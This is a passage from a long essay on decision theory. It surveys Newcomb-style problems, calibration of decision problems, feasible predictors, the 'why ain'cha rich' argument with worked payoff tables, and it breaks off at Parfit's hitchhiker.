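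Lewis wrote decades before anyone proposed FDT, so the following extension is not his. Suppose the predictor promises a million for whichever choice is irrational under FDT, and makes its forecasts by modelling the player's decision procedure. A follower of FDT compares what would happen if her procedure led to one-boxing with what would happen if it led to two-boxing. The forecast changes with the procedure's output, so the reasoning in the three cases still applies. Suppose one-boxing is irrational. Then the box would very probably be full if she one-boxed, which makes one-boxing rational. She also avoids the difficulty about certainty, because she can consider what would follow from an output even if she gives that output zero probability.

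But FDT has this protection only when the forecast depends on the procedure's output. Suppose the predictor tests for a gene variant that is common among one-boxers, and players don't know whether they carry it. Taking one box is evidence of having the variant, so followers of EDT take one. Followers of FDT take both, because supposing a different output doesn't change the player's genes, which is the reason MacAskill gave in the case of nationality. (The output might matter if the predictor learned about the variant by watching people who reason exactly as the player does.) One-boxing is therefore irrational under FDT, yet the predictor can openly promise a million to people it expects to one-box, and those who do will usually get it. This kind of predictor can reward choices that are irrational under FDT as easily as choices that are irrational under CDT.

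No decision theory can protect its followers from a predictor that rewards agents for how they reason, whatever they choose. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for everyone except followers of EDT. A follower of EDT knows that her opaque box is empty whatever she chooses, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A follower of CDT also takes both and gets $1,001,000. This setup involves no contradiction, because the reward doesn't depend on the choice and so can't make a choice rational. The predictor could exclude followers of CDT or FDT in the same way. A follower of FDT can suppose that her procedure produces a different output, but the predictor would still leave her opaque box empty because she uses that procedure.

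This predictor is easy to confuse with Newcomb's. Plommer (2017) objects to a summary of Lewis's argument that likens the ordinary game to one in which Omega rewards only evidential decision theorists. Of the two, only the ordinary game passes the substitution test.

### Being paid to decide irrationally

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015), in *Quick puzzle*, removes the predictor. He imagines someone who will get "oodles of money" if her next choice is irrational and nothing if it is rational, and asks what she should do. In older puzzles of this kind, the agent could rationally take a potion that made her irrational. That doesn't work here, because taking the potion would be her next choice, and a rational one.

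Suppose "irrational" means failing to choose the option with the highest expected value. An agent has two buttons, each of which pays a big prize if pressing it is irrational, and the left one also pays $1. If pressing either button is irrational, that button pays the big prize, so pressing it is rational. If pressing neither is irrational, neither pays the big prize and the left button is better by $1, so pressing the right one is irrational. This is Lewis's contradiction with $1 in place of his $1,000, but here it also affects followers of CDT, because the decision causes the payment.

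One of Pruss's readers proposed deciding rationally. That guarantees losing the money, which makes it a terrible strategy and therefore irrational. But being irrational wins the money, in which case the strategy wasn't terrible. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, treats choice puzzles like these as cases of cyclic reasoning and proposes a principle of acyclicity, which he regards as part of the logic of rational choice rather than a fix for a few odd cases.

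Other readers suggested consulting an astrologer, or making the next decision without thinking about the money. These suggestions treat "irrational" as describing how someone decides, which makes the offer consistent. A careless person may collect the money by accident, but a perfectly rational person can't, because if she chose carelessness to get the money, she would have a good reason for it. One reader concluded that we can't refute a theory of rationality by showing that its followers sometimes do worse. The example supports this, but only because it rewards a way of reasoning, as does the being that pays people for choosing alphabetically.

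### Calibrated problems and the smoking lesion

A story can be free of contradiction and still give the agent beliefs that would be false of anyone like her. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, proposes a test for this. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by listing the agent's beliefs and options, a description Demski calls a "decision-point". A decision procedure is then a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action, and a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. So to specify a problem, we have to say what would happen with a given procedure in it.

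Under Demski's definition, the outcome of a problem can depend on what the procedure would choose at several decision-points, as it does when Newcomb's predictor predicts a player's choice, but it cannot depend on how the procedure works. This excludes the alphabet-loving being but allows Newcomb's Revenge, in which the payoff depends on what someone would do in a different game.

A problem is calibrated for a procedure if, when that procedure faces it, the probabilities the problem gives the agent after each observation equal the true probabilities given that observation. Demski also considers a stricter version that would exclude predictors who deceive a simulated agent.

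The smoking lesion problem fails this test for an agent who knows that she follows CDT. In a group of 1,000 such agents, half of them with the lesion, everyone smokes, so learning that one of them smokes leaves her chance of having the lesion at 50%. But in the problem, smoking is supposed to be strong evidence of the lesion. That is false if everyone is like her, and even if it is true of the general population, it doesn't apply to her, because she already knows which rule she follows.

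Followers of EDT don't fit the problem easily either. If they all abstain, the probability of smoking is zero and they can't work out what smoking would be evidence of. Demski suggests assuming that every agent occasionally does something it didn't intend. Suppose that 1,000 followers of EDT intend to abstain, that half of them have the lesion, and that 2% smoke by accident. About ten of the accidental smokers have the lesion and ten don't. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, so a follower of EDT who knows these figures will smoke. Calibrated this way, the problem no longer separates EDT from CDT, which weakens what looked like the best case for CDT.

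Defenders of EDT reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, the "tickle defence". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, an agent who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Simon Huttegger has modelled deliberation step by step to test how widely this argument applies. He finds that EDT and CDT agree in more cases than people had thought, though not in all.

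Accidental slips can also make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can't foresee them, a habitual one-boxer who takes both boxes by accident gets both the million and the thousand. Players like her learn that two-boxers do better, so those who follow EDT start to two-box. EDT still recommends one-boxing only if the predictor can foresee the slips too.

Demski thinks the version with two transparent boxes passes his test, although it sounds as if it should fail because a player who would take both boxes never sees the million when the predictor is perfect. We can put any procedure into the game. The predictor works out what the procedure would do on seeing a million and fills the box accordingly, and the player then sees whatever is there. The smoking lesion story has no comparable account of how a lesion could make some followers of CDT smoke and others abstain.

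Calibration matters because decision theorists use these problems to criticise theories. Demski calls it "deeply unfair" to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then expect the right answer from her. Even if a problem fails the test for some procedures, he thinks we can still use it to judge a procedure it is calibrated for, or to compare two procedures if it is calibrated for both. If a procedure can't fit into a problem, he usually counts that in the procedure's favour, because its followers will never be in that situation.

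Lewis took a contrary view in his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*, which Demski quotes. He accepted that a fully rational agent, who knows her own mind, can never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational people, and he asked "what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent". His reply about the player who is already certain also relied on such a person, who doesn't know what standard she will follow.

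Demski traces the disagreement to different aims. Lewis wanted to advise people, who often don't know themselves well. Demski wants to design procedures that choose well, and a designer has no reason to build in mistaken beliefs. He adds that even agents who can't examine their own reasoning should learn from experience how they tend to behave, though he admits that real agents can remain badly mistaken.

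Each view seems right for its own purpose. A smoker who doesn't know what decision rule she follows can still ask whether to smoke, and "yes" is a sensible answer. But we can't use the problem to compare how well followers of CDT and EDT do if the beliefs they have in it would be false.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to repair the story by having the lesion affect people's decision rules instead of their cravings. Everybody wants to smoke and knows the statistics, but people with the lesion are more likely to reason in a way that leads them to smoke, so nobody can tell from a craving whether they have it. Eells objected that rational people all use the same rule, so a lesion couldn't affect which one they use. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so at least some of them must be wrong.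 His version works for people who don't know which rule they will end up using. Someone who knows that she follows CDT already has evidence that she has the lesion, so Demski's objection still applies to her.

### Which predictors could anyone build?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed wrote that Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal disagrees, because EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy is just over 50.05%. He thinks someone could reach that accuracy today by sorting people into categories.

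The categories might combine place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course. Most habits differ between groups, and one-boxing probably does too. In one of Neal's examples there are two groups:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all players | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| Members the predictor expects to take one box | 13.9%, picked at random | 100% |

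The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Without the random picks, those figures would be 73% and 89%. At 77% accuracy, the expected payoff under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

The predictor has to watch people who believe the game is real to find out how often each group one-boxes. It would need to fake a record of accurate forecasts, see what people do, and adjust the advertised accuracy until it matches what the predictor can really achieve. Neal admits that this would be expensive and would require an unscrupulous predictor.

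The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992, as Neal recounts. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but when the researchers looked back at the answers, they found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

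Besides accuracy across the whole population, Neal requires that nothing a player knows about herself should change her confidence in the forecast, whichever choice she makes. This requirement serves much the same purpose as Demski's calibration. Neal illustrates it with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. A contestant who is one knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty, as if it were transparent. MacAskill's predictor has the same defect if an English player knows that it bases its predictions on nationality.

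The requirement is easiest to meet if players don't know their category, as with a gene variant, but it can also hold approximately when they do. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and a player knows she belongs to a group containing 20% of the population. If she knows little about how people in either group choose, she should be about 63% confident in the forecast, which is still well above the threshold. Private knowledge is the biggest threat, since any player may decide she is unusual. Neal thinks someone could almost certainly achieve the necessary accuracy, but that what players could reasonably believe is a harder and ultimately empirical question.

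### Two boxes for ordinary predictors, one for a simulator

Neal thinks players should take both boxes against a predictor that uses categories. He argues for this with an "impersonal" version of the game, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Players know that either 80% or 20% of the population takes one box, and at first they think the two percentages are equally likely. If one-boxers are the majority, the predictor fills every player's box, and otherwise it fills none.

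A player who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

One-boxing is then worth $800,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is worth $201,000. One-boxers get rich only when there are many of them. But everyone has the same boxes, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whichever group is larger.

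In the standard game, the forecasts differ from person to person, so most one-boxers end up richer. Neal thinks the causal structure is still similar. Something in people's backgrounds affects both their choices and the statistics that the predictor uses. If a player knew what that was, she would take both boxes whatever it was, so he thinks she should also take both without knowing.

Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. He sees nothing wrong with the player choosing differently once she learns about the common cause, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box before she learns about it but not afterwards. Neal's feasible predictor makes the problem harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it gives Ahmed no new reason to change his mind.

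According to Neal, a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate each player's thoughts in detail. Nobody can simulate a human being this way, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. But if such a simulation were possible and would be conscious, a player couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and should give each a probability of one half.

If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

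0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Under CDT, one-boxing is better as long as the player thinks the probability that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. Neal finds it strange that Lewis named simulation as the ideal method of prediction without noticing that the player might be the one in the simulation.

Neal's result depends on the simulated player caring what happens to the real one. If the player cares only about herself, nothing she does as a simulation will benefit her, so under CDT she should choose as if she were real and take both boxes. She should also take both if simulations aren't conscious, because she would then know she is real. Neal mentions that a predictor could easily copy a player that was an AI program on an ordinary computer, but he regards that as a different problem, with its own puzzles about how many minds are involved.

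He also concedes that the simulation case may not count as Newcomb's problem, since the player can't be sure the predictor has already filled the box. If it doesn't count, he thinks nobody can run the game with a nearly perfect predictor. In either case, the version that seems most embarrassing for CDT, where one-boxers almost always get the million, would not be a counterexample. But this depends on his claim that only simulation could be that accurate. He expects larger sets of categories to do better than his examples, and he doesn't say how accurate they could become. If they could reach 99%, followers of CDT would still take both boxes and nearly always leave with $1,000.

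## Deciding whether bigger winnings show better reasoning

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" A two-boxer can't blame bad luck, because she could have foreseen the result beforehand.

### The argument in steps

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, turn the question into an argument with numbered steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces. In slightly different words, it goes:

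1. People who one-box in Newcomb problems get more, on average, than people who two-box.
2. Everyone can see that step 1 is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take an option that is foreseeably worse.

From step 4 they conclude that one-boxing is rational.

Few people object to the first two steps, which follow from the description of the predictor. Critics focus on the inference from step 4 to the conclusion. They can also object that step 4 is ambiguous, because the comparison could be between two-boxers and one-boxers or between one player's two options, given the boxes in front of her.

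We sometimes judge decisions by their results, and Wells gives a case where this is plainly right. Each month, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. A player may take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for nothing and gains an average of $1,000 a month, while Dudley always pays and loses an average of $2,000. Both men face the same odds, so only Watson's better choices can explain the gap.

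Wells thinks winnings are evidence of good reasoning only when the people we compare had the same opportunities. Whether one-boxers and two-boxers had the same opportunities depends on how we sort them.

### Two ways to compare the same 200 players

Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play against a 99% accurate predictor, and that it makes exactly one mistake about each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average for the group |
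|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 players get $1,000,000 each | 1 player gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 player gets $1,001,000 | 99 players get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among everyone who met the problem, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers (last column). But two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in both of the other columns, which compare only players who met the same boxes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because nearly all the full boxes went to one-boxers. If each group had 50 full boxes and 50 empty ones, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

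A causal decision theorist says that judging choices by the last column confuses choosing well with having better boxes. On her view, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) put it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, it is irrelevant that followers of EDT tend to walk into better rooms. Arif Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the player's situation but says, in a passage Schwarz quotes, that this "looks beside the point". He thinks we should group players by the information they have when they choose. Nobody in Newcomb's problem can see into the opaque box, so all 200 players belong in one group.

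Ahmed can't say that we should always compare all players, because that comparison counts against EDT when both boxes are transparent. In that case, people who leave the visible thousand dollars behind are far richer on average than people who take it, yet EDT recommends taking it. Ahmed replies that a player who sees an empty box can't foresee getting a million whatever she does, so he puts her in a different group from a player who sees a full one. Defenders of FDT put both players in the same group and count the difference in average winnings as support for FDT.

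### Could two-boxers have had the million?

Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew a different conclusion from two-boxers' smaller winnings. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays generously for irrational behaviour, irrational people will do well. Lewis agreed, though he preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward. He added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "there were no millions to be had" by the time they chose.

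This reply begs the question as an argument for CDT, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. Lewis knew this from his impossibility proof and called the result a standoff. But the reply works well enough as a defence. It gives two-boxers an explanation of their smaller winnings that is consistent with their theory, so they don't have to treat those winnings as evidence against it.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls Lewis's reply the "opportunity defence" and attacks it with an example adapted from the literature on free will. Jones can press a button marked M, which does nothing by itself, or a button marked O, which pays him $1,000. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that must appear a few seconds before anyone decides to press M, but can also appear in people who go on to press O. If the chip detects the pattern, a man called Black reprograms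 the machine to pay Jones an extra $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing, and everyone who presses it gets the million. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, since Black did nothing to stop him. He also argues that Jones could not have pressed M without getting the million, since Black stood ready to prevent that. If both claims are true, Jones could have had the million, so he can't say he never had the opportunity.

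The second claim relies on the idea, which many philosophers accept in Harry Frankfurt's examples, that someone who is ready to block an act takes away the opportunity to perform it, even if he never has to step in. Ahmed claims only that people who accept this idea can't use the opportunity defence in Jones's case. A two-boxer could reject the idea. He could also say that Jones couldn't have pressed M because the pattern was missing, but then it is hard to see what Jones was deciding.

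### A predictor that looks at eyes

Wells supports the opportunity defence with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque one if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. If one-boxers in this game tend to have blue eyes, they are richer on average than two-boxers, but nobody thinks they choose better. Blue gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the other box, while Green does as well as she can.

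Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan. The predictor fills the box for people with some neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks this property matters in the same way as blue eyes, and concludes that the winners in both games had better opportunities.

Bluecomb shows that step 1 of the argument isn't enough by itself. It less clearly shows what is wrong with the argument in Newcomb's problem, because the two games differ in ways that one-boxers consider important. Green's box would have been empty even if she had always been going to take one box, whereas in Newcomb's problem a brain scan would very probably have detected the difference. The players in Bluecomb also know their own eye colour, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as Wells points out. Ahmed can therefore put Blue and Green in separate groups without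 changing his verdict on Newcomb's problem.

Wells could answer that a player can't change yesterday's brain scan, just as she can't change her eyes. That is true, but it matters only if we should hold fixed everything the player can't causally affect, and one-boxers deny that we should.

### Games in which followers of EDT end up poorer

A causal decision theorist would have a better answer if she could find a fair game in which followers of EDT lose. Wells begins with the fact that followers of EDT will sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 90% accurate. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. But even after paying a small fee, she ends up richer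 than a follower of CDT, so Wells needs a game in which the predictor doesn't fill the boxes.

His solution, Newcomb Coin Toss, uses the cheque, the invoice and the fair coin from Watson and Dudley's game. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for nothing, the light goes on.
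- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects her to buy, the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to decide.

The player can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Paying $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing seems absurd. But suppose that Eva follows EDT, thinks the predictor is perfect, and sees that the light is on. If she buys, the predictor must have expected that, and in that case the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque. She would be certain of a $3,000 profit. If she takes the box for nothing, there is a one in three chance that it holds the invoice. The values under EDT are:

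| What Eva does first | Value of buying | Value of taking it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and sees the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Looks and sees the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Pays $2,000 not to look | −$4,000 | −$1,000 |

If Eva looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees and lose an average of $2,000. So she pays the fee instead, takes the box for nothing and loses an average of $1,000. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for nothing whatever it shows and gains an average of $1,000. A fair coin determined what went into everyone's boxes, so Eva can't blame her losses on having worse boxes.

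Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for nothing. Wells rejects this excuse because Casey can't bind herself either and still does well.

Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. In Ahmed's view, the story could describe four different problems, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. He also offers his own game, in which the two groups have equal opportunities and followers of CDT do worse. According to Weatherson, the central complaint is that the comparison isn't like for like, because Eva and Casey have different evidence about something that affects the first choice. Eva knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage, and Casey knows that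 she will follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two women don't face the same problem.

Weatherson finds this reply self-defeating. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT believes that her opaque box is empty and a follower of EDT believes that hers is full. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, the original argument is unfair too. Ahmed could answer that two people who are still undecided in Newcomb's problem can have the same beliefs, whereas Wells's example requires Eva and Casey to expect different things of themselves from the start. That answer has some force, but it limits the original argument to players who don't know what their own theory will tell them to do. This is an odd restriction for an argument that begins with what everyone can foresee.

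### The baseball bets

Frank Arntzenius devised an earlier game of this kind. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, a bettor must choose one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both her choice and the game's result tells her whether she will win her bet.

Under EDT, she bets on the Red Sox every time. If she has heard that she will win, the choice is between winning $2 and winning $1. If she has heard that she will lose, it is between losing $1 and losing $2. Under CDT, according to Arntzenius, she ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees. The results over 100 games are:

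| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, wins $2 each | 90 games, loses $1 each | −$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, wins $1 each | 10 games, loses $2 each | $0.70 |

Ahmed and Price make two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons they take from Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe that she affects the past. This objection is plausible because a bettor who has heard that she will win, and who thinks she can still pick either team, seems able to determine the result of the game by her choice.

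The other is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts this criticism and explains it by distinguishing what the bettor expects before the announcement from what she expects after it. Before it, she expects betting on the Yankees to pay better, and EDT doesn't yet recommend anything else. After it, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, which she now expects to pay better. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always finish a dollar ahead of those who bet on the Yankees.

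This second objection has the same form as the two-boxers' reply, and its table shows the same reversal as the table of 200 players, but the two sides have swapped. Defenders of EDT now want to compare people within each column instead of using the average, while their opponents point to the average. Each side has a reason for changing. A follower of EDT groups people by what they know, and here the bettors know something. A follower of CDT wants to compare people in the same circumstances, and both bettors get the same 90 Yankees wins. But neither reason will persuade someone who rejects the theory it comes from.

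This game raises a further problem for CDT. If a player has heard that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win, and CDT then recommends betting on them. Wells shows that she can stick to the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two in three chance of winning, which she can't think while expecting to lose a bet on them. So a follower of CDT makes the steady profit of 70 cents only if she has no opinion about how she will bet. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids this problem, because CDT recommends taking the box for free whatever the player believes.

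Isaacs and Levinstein find both Arntzenius's and Wells's examples unconvincing and propose another. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

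Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light in front of him earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In one version of the example, his probability of torture on seeing red is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. Under EDT, he should pay if he cares enough about the difference. Yet people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they also lose the money. A defender of EDT could point out that a smaller share of the payers' red lights go with torture. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this is only because payers have produced extra red lights. That seems right, since how often people are tortured seems to matter more than how often red lights go with torture.

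### A game with a demon and a coin

Weatherson's own example doesn't depend on the players' having different beliefs when they choose differently. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon that hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. Before the game, it predicted the player's whole plan, meaning what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If her words give it no useful information, or if they surprise it, it tosses a coin of its own. The player's payoffs are:

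| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down". The demon has almost certainly foreseen this, so it takes "Down" to mean tails and she gets 44. If she were the kind of player who also says "Up" after tails, the demon would have to guess, and she would average 34. The EDT follower therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

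A CDT follower's choice after tails depends on which version of CDT she follows. All versions agree about Newcomb's problem, because one option there is better whatever the predictor expected. Here "Up" is better if the demon expected "Up", by 34 to 22, and "Down" is better if it expected "Down", by 44 to 40. On one version, which the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends, the player adds up the payoffs for each option, and "Up" wins by 74 to 66. She therefore says "Up" whatever the coin shows, the demon learns nothing, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

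The follower of EDT is 10 ahead after tails and loses this money after heads. Both players say the same thing after heads, but she gets 40 while the other player averages 220, because the demon can read only her.

Weatherson then replaces the 400 with another positive number *x*, which doesn't change what either player does. Gallow's follower now averages (108 + *x*)/4, which is less than 42 if *x* is below 60. So which theory makes its followers richer depends on a payoff after heads, although the theories differ only on what to do after tails. Weatherson thinks this is the flaw in judging theories by winnings. On both theories, an agent should look at what can still happen, but judging by winnings favours the theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset.

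This doesn't prove EDT false, and Weatherson doesn't claim it does. Some versions of CDT recommend "Down" too. He criticises anyone who rejects CDT because its followers are poorer in Newcomb's problem but keeps EDT even though its followers are poorer here. That criticism doesn't assume CDT, so it doesn't beg the question against one-boxers. It also doesn't apply to FDT, as Weatherson acknowledges, because defenders of FDT do want to know which way of deciding would have been best to have from the outset.

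### Wealth created and wealth held

Most two-boxers still want some connection between choosing well and doing well. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for one in an imaginary conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe first proposes to equalise their opportunities by comparing how each would do over a long run with the same boxes. This works for Newcomb's problem but not for another game they have played, in which $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player *not* to open. The predictor is right 80% of the time.

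Someone who always opens the black door finds the money 20% of the time. A second person who faced the same series of doors and always opened the white one would find it 80% of the time, but only because the predictor would usually be wrong about her. The comparison is therefore between a predictable person and an unpredictable one. It also makes choosing either door look irrational, since the same reasoning applies to someone who always opens the white door.

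Chloe eventually gives up on equal opportunities. She compares each person with what that person could have got from the same boxes. With two options A and B, the wealth that a player creates by choosing A is

Σ P(K | A) × [u(A and K) − u(B and K)]

where each K is a way the boxes might have been filled. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem creates $1,000. A one-boxer creates −$1,000, because she leaves that much behind, although she holds far more when she goes home. In the door game both options create −$60, so either is permissible. Gallow's suggestion is that created wealth is a sign of rationality and held wealth isn't.

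Erica illustrates a drawback of the proposal with a two-envelope game. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

| | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have paid | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe's rule requires her to take X, and she will predictably end up with half as much as Erica. Erica thinks this is silly. Chloe accepts the result and says that the world can predictably punish rational people.

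Chloe's rule is consistent, and it handles the door game, which her earlier attempts didn't. But it treats the million dollars already in the box as part of the situation Erica faced, so she gets no credit for it, whereas Erica thinks she secures the million by one-boxing. Someone who doesn't already accept CDT has no reason to prefer Chloe's rule.

### Why the argument ends in deadlock

Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that isn't evidence for CDT. He concludes that winnings matter only when people face the same choice, and asks what counts as the same choice.

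Schwarz's own answer is that everything outside the agent's control must be the same, including what is in the opaque box, while Ahmed's is that the agents' information must be the same. Schwarz admits that he can't defend his answer without begging the question, but says that Ahmed can't defend his without doing so either. Ahmed's answer amounts to judging theories by their expected returns at the time of choice, which, as Wells complained, are just the values that EDT assigns.

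The dinner is a poor model of Newcomb's problem. It fails the substitution test because the host rewards guests for the theory they endorse, whatever they pick. This doesn't affect Schwarz's argument about what counts as the same choice, which also applies to Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that both sides ought to accept. He proposes that comparing winnings is fair only if the agents' circumstances are the same apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. If "making a difference" means causing, the contents of the box must be the same for both players, and the argument against CDT fails. If it means providing evidence, the contents may vary with the choice, and the argument succeeds. The argument therefore works only if we first reject the causal reading, which amounts to rejecting CDT.

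Bales objects that a popular argument for CDT assumes its conclusion in the same way. The argument starts from the truism that we should do what makes a difference, and reaches CDT by interpreting "making a difference" as causing.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden accept that the original argument ends in deadlock but think they have a version that doesn't. In their example, a perfect predictor called Houdini decides what to put in three crates based on which one he expects the agent to choose. If he expects A, then A holds $1,000,000 and B holds more. If he expects B, then A and B hold the same amount and C holds more. If he expects C, all three are empty.

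A follower of CDT who knows how she reasons will rule out A, because B never pays less and sometimes pays more. Once she is certain that she won't choose A, she is certain that Houdini didn't expect it, and then she prefers C to B for the same reason. She chooses C and gets nothing, while people who choose A get a million.

In Newcomb's problem, each side does better by its own way of comparing people, but according to Hare and Hedden, only one side does here. If we hold the contents of the crates fixed, the person who chose C would have got nothing from any of the three crates, because all were empty, so the causal comparison is a tie. If we let the contents vary with the choice, choosing A pays a million dollars more than choosing C.

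Bales answers that a tie is all a causal decision theorist needs. The argument against her requires that people who choose C do *worse*, and on the causal comparison they don't. To say they do, Hare and Hedden must first reject that comparison, as in the original argument. Bales seems right that this doesn't refute causal decision theory. But someone who chooses C can say only that she lost nothing by it, while a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say she got $1,000 more than she would have by choosing differently.

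## Separating a profitable disposition from a rational choice

Two-boxers can admit that they would be richer if they were one-boxers. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, has a character called Rachel admit this in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his Read the Sequences essay. Rachel has taken the thousand and missed the million. She wishes she were the type who refuses the thousand, like Irene, who got rich by refusing it, but she still thinks she was right to take it. Her position makes sense only if we can judge a person's disposition to choose separately from the choice itself.

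It is easy to confuse a profitable disposition with a rational choice in Newcomb's original problem, because the player can't see whether the million is there. In the next two problems, she already has the large prize, or can see it, when she decides whether to act on the disposition that won it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $100 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he reads intentions very well and will drive off if he thinks she won't pay.

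Yudkowsky and Soares, who name the puzzle after Derek Parfit, use a fare of $1,000. They value the traveller's survival at $1,000,000 and make the driver 99% accurate. If we keep their other figures but lower the fare to $100, and assume that he judges both kinds of traveller equally well, the results are:

| What she would do in the city | Chance of a ride | Value if she gets there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
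| Pay | 99% | $999,900 | $989,901 |
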